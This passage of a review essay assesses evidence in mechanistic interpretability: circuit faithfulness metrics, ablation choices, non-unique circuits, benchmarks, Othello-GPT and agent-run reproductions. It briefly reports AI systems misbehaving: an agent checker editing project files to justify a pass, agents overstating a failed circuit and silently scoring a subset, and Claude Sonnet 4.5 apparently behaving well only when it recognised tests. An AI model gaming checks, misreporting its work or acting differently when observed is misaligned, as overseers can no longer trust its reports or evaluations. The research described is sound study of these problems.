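This doesn't fix the problem with the toy example, because the illusory direction also passes the corrected test. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between illusory and genuine directions artificial in this network, since rotating the axes gives the illusory direction the role of the genuine one. The evidence from GPT-2 is more convincing. If the MLP carried the position of the name, copying its whole activation should have copied the position too. The MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues argue that this would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating components, which they find implausible.

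Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is significant. Both groups think this MLP has little to do with the name's position. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall. It trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces one answer.

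Geiger co-wrote the reply and then the ICLR conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the word "illusion" but attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" and says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. It also reports an even stronger illusory direction in an MLP whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers, so DAS can fail the same random-network control that earlier methods failed.

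### Testing the whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher first states what information each part of the model uses, then swaps every activation for one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Their activations can then come from any sentence with the repeated name in the same position, whoever the people are. Wang and colleagues found that these heads also pass on which name it is, so performance should drop somewhat and expose the gap. The usual score is

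(*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*),

where *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ₛ is its loss after the swaps, and *L*₀ is its loss when the swaps ignore the hypothesis and are completely random. A score of 1 means that all the performance survived.

Redwood tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns like ABABA, in a two-layer model. Interventions based on the standard account of these heads preserved well under half of their contribution, while those based on a more detailed account preserved most of it. The standard account was roughly right about the heads' behavior but left out much of the mechanism.

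A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis. A hypothesis in which every detail is relevant allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score, and one with two mistakes can score well if they cancel out. The full test also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders left such tests out of their experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), noting that the tests are often intractable.

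### Scores that depend on the ablation

Most circuit studies use simpler ablations, and Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can change the result completely. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method. They then rescored the IOI circuit in several ways, removing connections instead of whole heads, using activations from another sentence instead of averages, and ablating at every token instead of only those the circuit leaves out.

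The 87% score changed to values ranging from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit's output differs from the model's on many sentences.

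A score can depend on the ablation without being arbitrary, because different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is well defined only once the ablation is specified. They sensibly advise reporting the method precisely, since a score like "87% faithful" is hard to interpret without it.

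### Many circuits for one behaviour

Many different circuits can get a perfect score on the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

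They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fit, with 159 perfect matches in total. These matches passed the interchange test from causal abstraction, so weak tests alone don't explain the ambiguity.

Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale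 should have to show why. They add that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control behaviour.

Researchers can repeat the search for a circuit in a language model to see whether they get the same one, even though they can't check every circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three tasks. They used fast methods that estimate the effect of patching each connection. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

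Across 100 resamples of the same data, the average overlap was 0.561. With newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts, it was about 0.8. Resampling repeats some examples and omits about a third, so less varied data may partly explain the lower figure. The fast methods also add noise, but even exact patching effects in GPT-2 small varied between inputs, often with a standard deviation of about half the mean.

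Changing the settings had larger effects. One task was to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. On this task, two settings of the same method gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only 3 in common. The circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, so their accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either.

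Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They point out that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, since better estimates might remove some of it. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so a circuit's core could be stable while its outer connections change. They studied only one family of search methods, though others also average noisy scores and select which connections to keep.

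### Better than random

This does not mean that published circuits are arbitrary. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits against three strict criteria: a circuit should perform the task as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing that helps with the task, and it should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand met all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered, the induction circuit met two and a circuit for completing Python documentation met one. The IOI circuit and the circuit for predicting later years met none.

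These are demanding standards, and a useful approximation can fail them. The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random subnetworks. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks that kept 90% of the model's connections. Both it and the later-years circuit were larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the later-years circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The circuits clearly include parts of the model that matter for the task, but beating random subnetworks doesn't rule out a different circuit that does just as well.

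Anthropic has moved to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a more readable substitute, similar to an SAE. They then check the findings by intervening on the original model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 2025 method also took attention patterns as given, so it could not have explained why the name movers attend to Mary instead of John, which is the central claim of the IOI circuit.

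## Do findings survive known answers, simple baselines and repetition?

Nobody knows which circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between the names Mary and John, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit against the right answer. They can avoid this problem by building a network to run an algorithm they chose, then testing whether an interpretability method recovers it.

### Networks with known algorithms

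*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler for this purpose. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The programming language has operations that match those of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Tracr then computes weights that make a transformer run the program, without any training.

Most of the resulting networks' weights and activations are zero and none of their features overlap, so a method might do well on them and still fail on a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to run such programs. They assigned each step of a program to one component of the network. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value on another input, and penalised the network if its output differed from what the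 program would produce with the same swap at that step.

This still allows the unassigned components to contribute to the computation. For example, a network meant to compute 3*x* + 2 in one of its three internal nodes can be perfectly accurate and pass every swap on that node while the other two nodes still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the networks until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation example.

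They then tried five search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off (*p* ≈ 0.0004). The difference was much less clear in an earlier comparison, which used circuits that people had worked out by hand. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, did poorly in its basic form but well in a refined one. Failure on these networks counts against a method more than success counts in its favor, because each network does one small task with a simple algorithm that somebody chose. The networks also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test SAEs.

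The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one network of this kind, but most of its tests use ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms are unknown. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. GPT-2 small, the most studied model in circuit research, gets 92% on indirect object identification and no more than 10% on any of the other tasks.

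The benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness,

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so it can't win with one lucky size. One score is the area under the resulting curve. Another is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises a circuit for outperforming the model as well as for falling short. That deals with the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues had found.

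Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the model's connections found the best circuits. On a second track, methods had to find where a model stores a particular variable, and a method passed if changing the variable there changed the output as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The comparison favours DAS because it trains on labelled examples of the variable and SAEs do not. But that difference less easily explains why SAE features did no better than neurons, which also get no training for the task.

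*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on both tracks. Combining several methods helped with circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. For variables, the gains came from more flexible, nonlinear ways of reading the activations. Those gains may mean less than they seem to, because Denis Sutter and colleagues showed, also in 2025, that with a flexible enough nonlinear map, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Their maps got a perfect score on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

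### Simple baselines

A finding can also be accurate but less useful than what a simpler method provides. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Atticus Geiger and others released in January 2025, tested SAEs on detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models and had a language model write examples with and without each concept.

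The detection test used the same score as the labelling tests, where 0.5 is guessing. SAE features chosen by their labels averaged 0.695. A much simpler method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, scored 0.942. SAE features chosen with labelled examples reached about 0.92, so much of the difference came from bad feature labels. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, did almost as well as the features chosen with labelled examples.

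For steering, a judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean, so a response that failed completely on any of these got zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for the difference of averages and 0.165 for SAEs. AxBench's own new method, a trained direction, scored 0.543. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that using only features with a strong effect on the output made SAEs two to three times better at steering. So AxBench understated what SAEs could do, though prompting had scored more than five times as high.

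Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training set. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with that many datasets, some wins will come from luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods improved the results overall, and found that it didn't do so consistently. SAEs also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simpler methods produced similar results.

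In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, while probes using a few SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

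The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and made basic research on them a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool and still recommended them for exploring data and noticing problems in it. This distinction is reasonable because someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe directly, whereas the appeal of an SAE is that it might find something nobody thought to label. None of these comparisons measured that kind of discovery very well.

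The DeepMind result counts slightly against the strong claim that SAE features are the concepts the network itself uses, although poor results on a task don't make a feature's label false. The team later explained that they had expected interpretable classifiers to generalise better, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The instability of SAE features between training runs also counts against the claim. SAE features and neurons tied in MIB, which gives some support to Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly.

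### Othello-GPT

Repeating a study can also show that researchers found something real but described it wrongly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello to find out whether it kept track of the board. They never gave it the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong about 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights, so the probe alone didn't account for the accuracy. Li and colleagues then used the nonlinear probe to edit the activations so that one piece changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to the moves legal on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded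 that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Neel Nanda reran the analysis in 2023 and found that the second conclusion was wrong. The model plays both sides, so each move depends on which pieces belong to the player making it. Nanda's linear probes, trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white", classified more than 99% of squares correctly in the later layers. Adding or subtracting the linear direction also changed the predicted moves about as well as the original edits.

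The earlier linear probes failed because a piece's colour depends on the product of two values. The first, *s*, is 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. The second, *t*, is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when *s* × *t* = 1. No weighted sum of *s* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can multiply them.

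The finding that the model represents the board therefore held up, but the claim about the form of that representation did not. The first study's numbers could all be right and its description still wrong, because the researchers had picked the variables that are natural for a person watching the game. Exact repetition would never have exposed this error. Finding it took someone who suspected that the representation should be linear and looked for variables that would make it so. Researchers who studied the model further in 2024 found that it seemed to update the board with many narrow rules, so the term "world model" may also suggest something more orderly than what the model contains.

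### Two explanations of the same task

The other well-known dispute involves networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and each network is trained to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as shuffle *a* followed by shuffle *b*. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles, with this way of combining them, a group.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the networks turn shuffles into matrices. Group theory provides ways of assigning a matrix ρ(*a*) to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles. On their account, the network's score for a candidate answer *c* is a sum of terms like

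trace(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, everything cancels to leave the identity matrix, which gives the largest trace. Different training runs used different sets of matrices, but the algorithm seemed to be the same.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied similar networks and found what looked like a different algorithm, based on subsets of shuffles called cosets. One coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place. If *a* moves the first card to third place, and *b* moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the answer must move the first card to fifth. Enough facts like this leave only one possible answer. The two accounts are mathematically related, so a network that tracks cosets will also produce patterns that look like evidence that it uses matrices.

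In 2024 a third team, Wilson Wu and colleagues, partly reconciled the two accounts and found structure that both had missed. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network, with less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The team could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. By this standard the other 55% of networks remain unexplained, though a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is false for them.

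*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as two partly correct accounts that nobody could compare because their methods differed. The outcome is also a real case of the identifiability problem. Both earlier studies had gone through peer review, and the networks were small enough for anyone to check every possible input.

### Rerunning the work

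Such disputes are rare partly because few people repeat the experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reads a project's report and also runs its code and data. They tried it on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

That figure is not a failure rate for the published literature, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and humans wrote only ten. It also counts a project as failed if any of three automated runs flagged any item on a checklist that included missing packages and repetitive code. Three human experts, all co-authors, checked the projects with the same checklist, one expert per project. The automated system caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and flagged 51 that they had not.

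One human-written project lacked the code for its probing and adversarial tests, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open. One agent reported that its evidence strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent calculated a score from the first 20 examples without saying so, and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset. When Bai and colleagues stopped their system from running code, its agreement with the human experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, so reading a paper carefully is a poor substitute for running its code. The checker also needs supervision, because in early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

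AI systems can also repeat a study without its code. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system only the central claims of 16 papers and had it design the experiments. Human judges scored it between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work. These scores rate method and execution, so a well-run experiment could score highly even if its results contradicted the original paper.

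Even agreement with a published result may show little. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each part of six published circuits does. The agent's answers matched the human explanations fairly well, but a simpler system that saw one fixed batch of results and ran no experiments of its own also matched them fairly well.

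One reason is that the model had already learned some of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit without any data, it listed specific heads and their roles. This problem would have been easy to miss, because the model gave no sign of recognising the task during the experiments and its reproduction was imperfect. But memory didn't fully explain its performance, which fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of the experimental evidence.

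The published answers can be wrong as well. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against that label would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer, based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. Human groupings beat random ones in all five circuits tested this way, which is good evidence that they capture something real. But no human grouping scored above 0.21, so the boundaries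 between the groups are far from sharp.

### Is the programme worth continuing?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that more careful experiments would not be enough to fix the problem. They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules. They argue that because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases where much of the danger lies. They add that a decade of work has produced excitement about one method after another but almost no practical benefit.

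The argument about compression is strong against the hope of understanding a whole model at once, but weaker against explaining one behaviour, since that explanation doesn't have to summarise everything else. Their account of the field's history is also harsher than the evidence supports. For instance, they write as if all saliency maps had failed the randomisation test, when only some had. They open by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but later say, more accurately, that it had deprioritised sparse autoencoders.

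They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. AxBench gives this mixed support, because a simple, similar method, the difference of averages, was excellent at detecting concepts but far worse than prompting at steering.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Over the previous year, they had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. They regret spending much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how useful a given improvement was.

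Their main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was useful even though nobody knew how the model recognises a test.

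The team don't claim that the ambitious programme is impossible or that others should abandon it, so their decision doesn't retract earlier findings. Some readers objected that asking every project to show a practical benefit would discourage the open-ended curiosity behind most great discoveries. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies to the pragmatic turn by defending full understanding as the goal and citing progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

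Anthropic's interpretability team, long the leading advocates of full understanding, announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and partly because the team needs to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Neither reason is evidence about whether the team's published circuits are accurate. The new plan also keeps some basic science. Accuracy still matters for practical work, because a monitor that reads a model's activations has to interpret them correctly.

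Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to make that question easier to settle. Researchers could post replications, failed attempts and small corrections at any time, and trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would flag every claim that relied on it. Lan and colleagues would let guidelines develop from these discussions, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. The correction to the previous-token head would belong on the platform because it is too small for its own paper. But researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and the platform depends on active users, whom Lan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet recruited.
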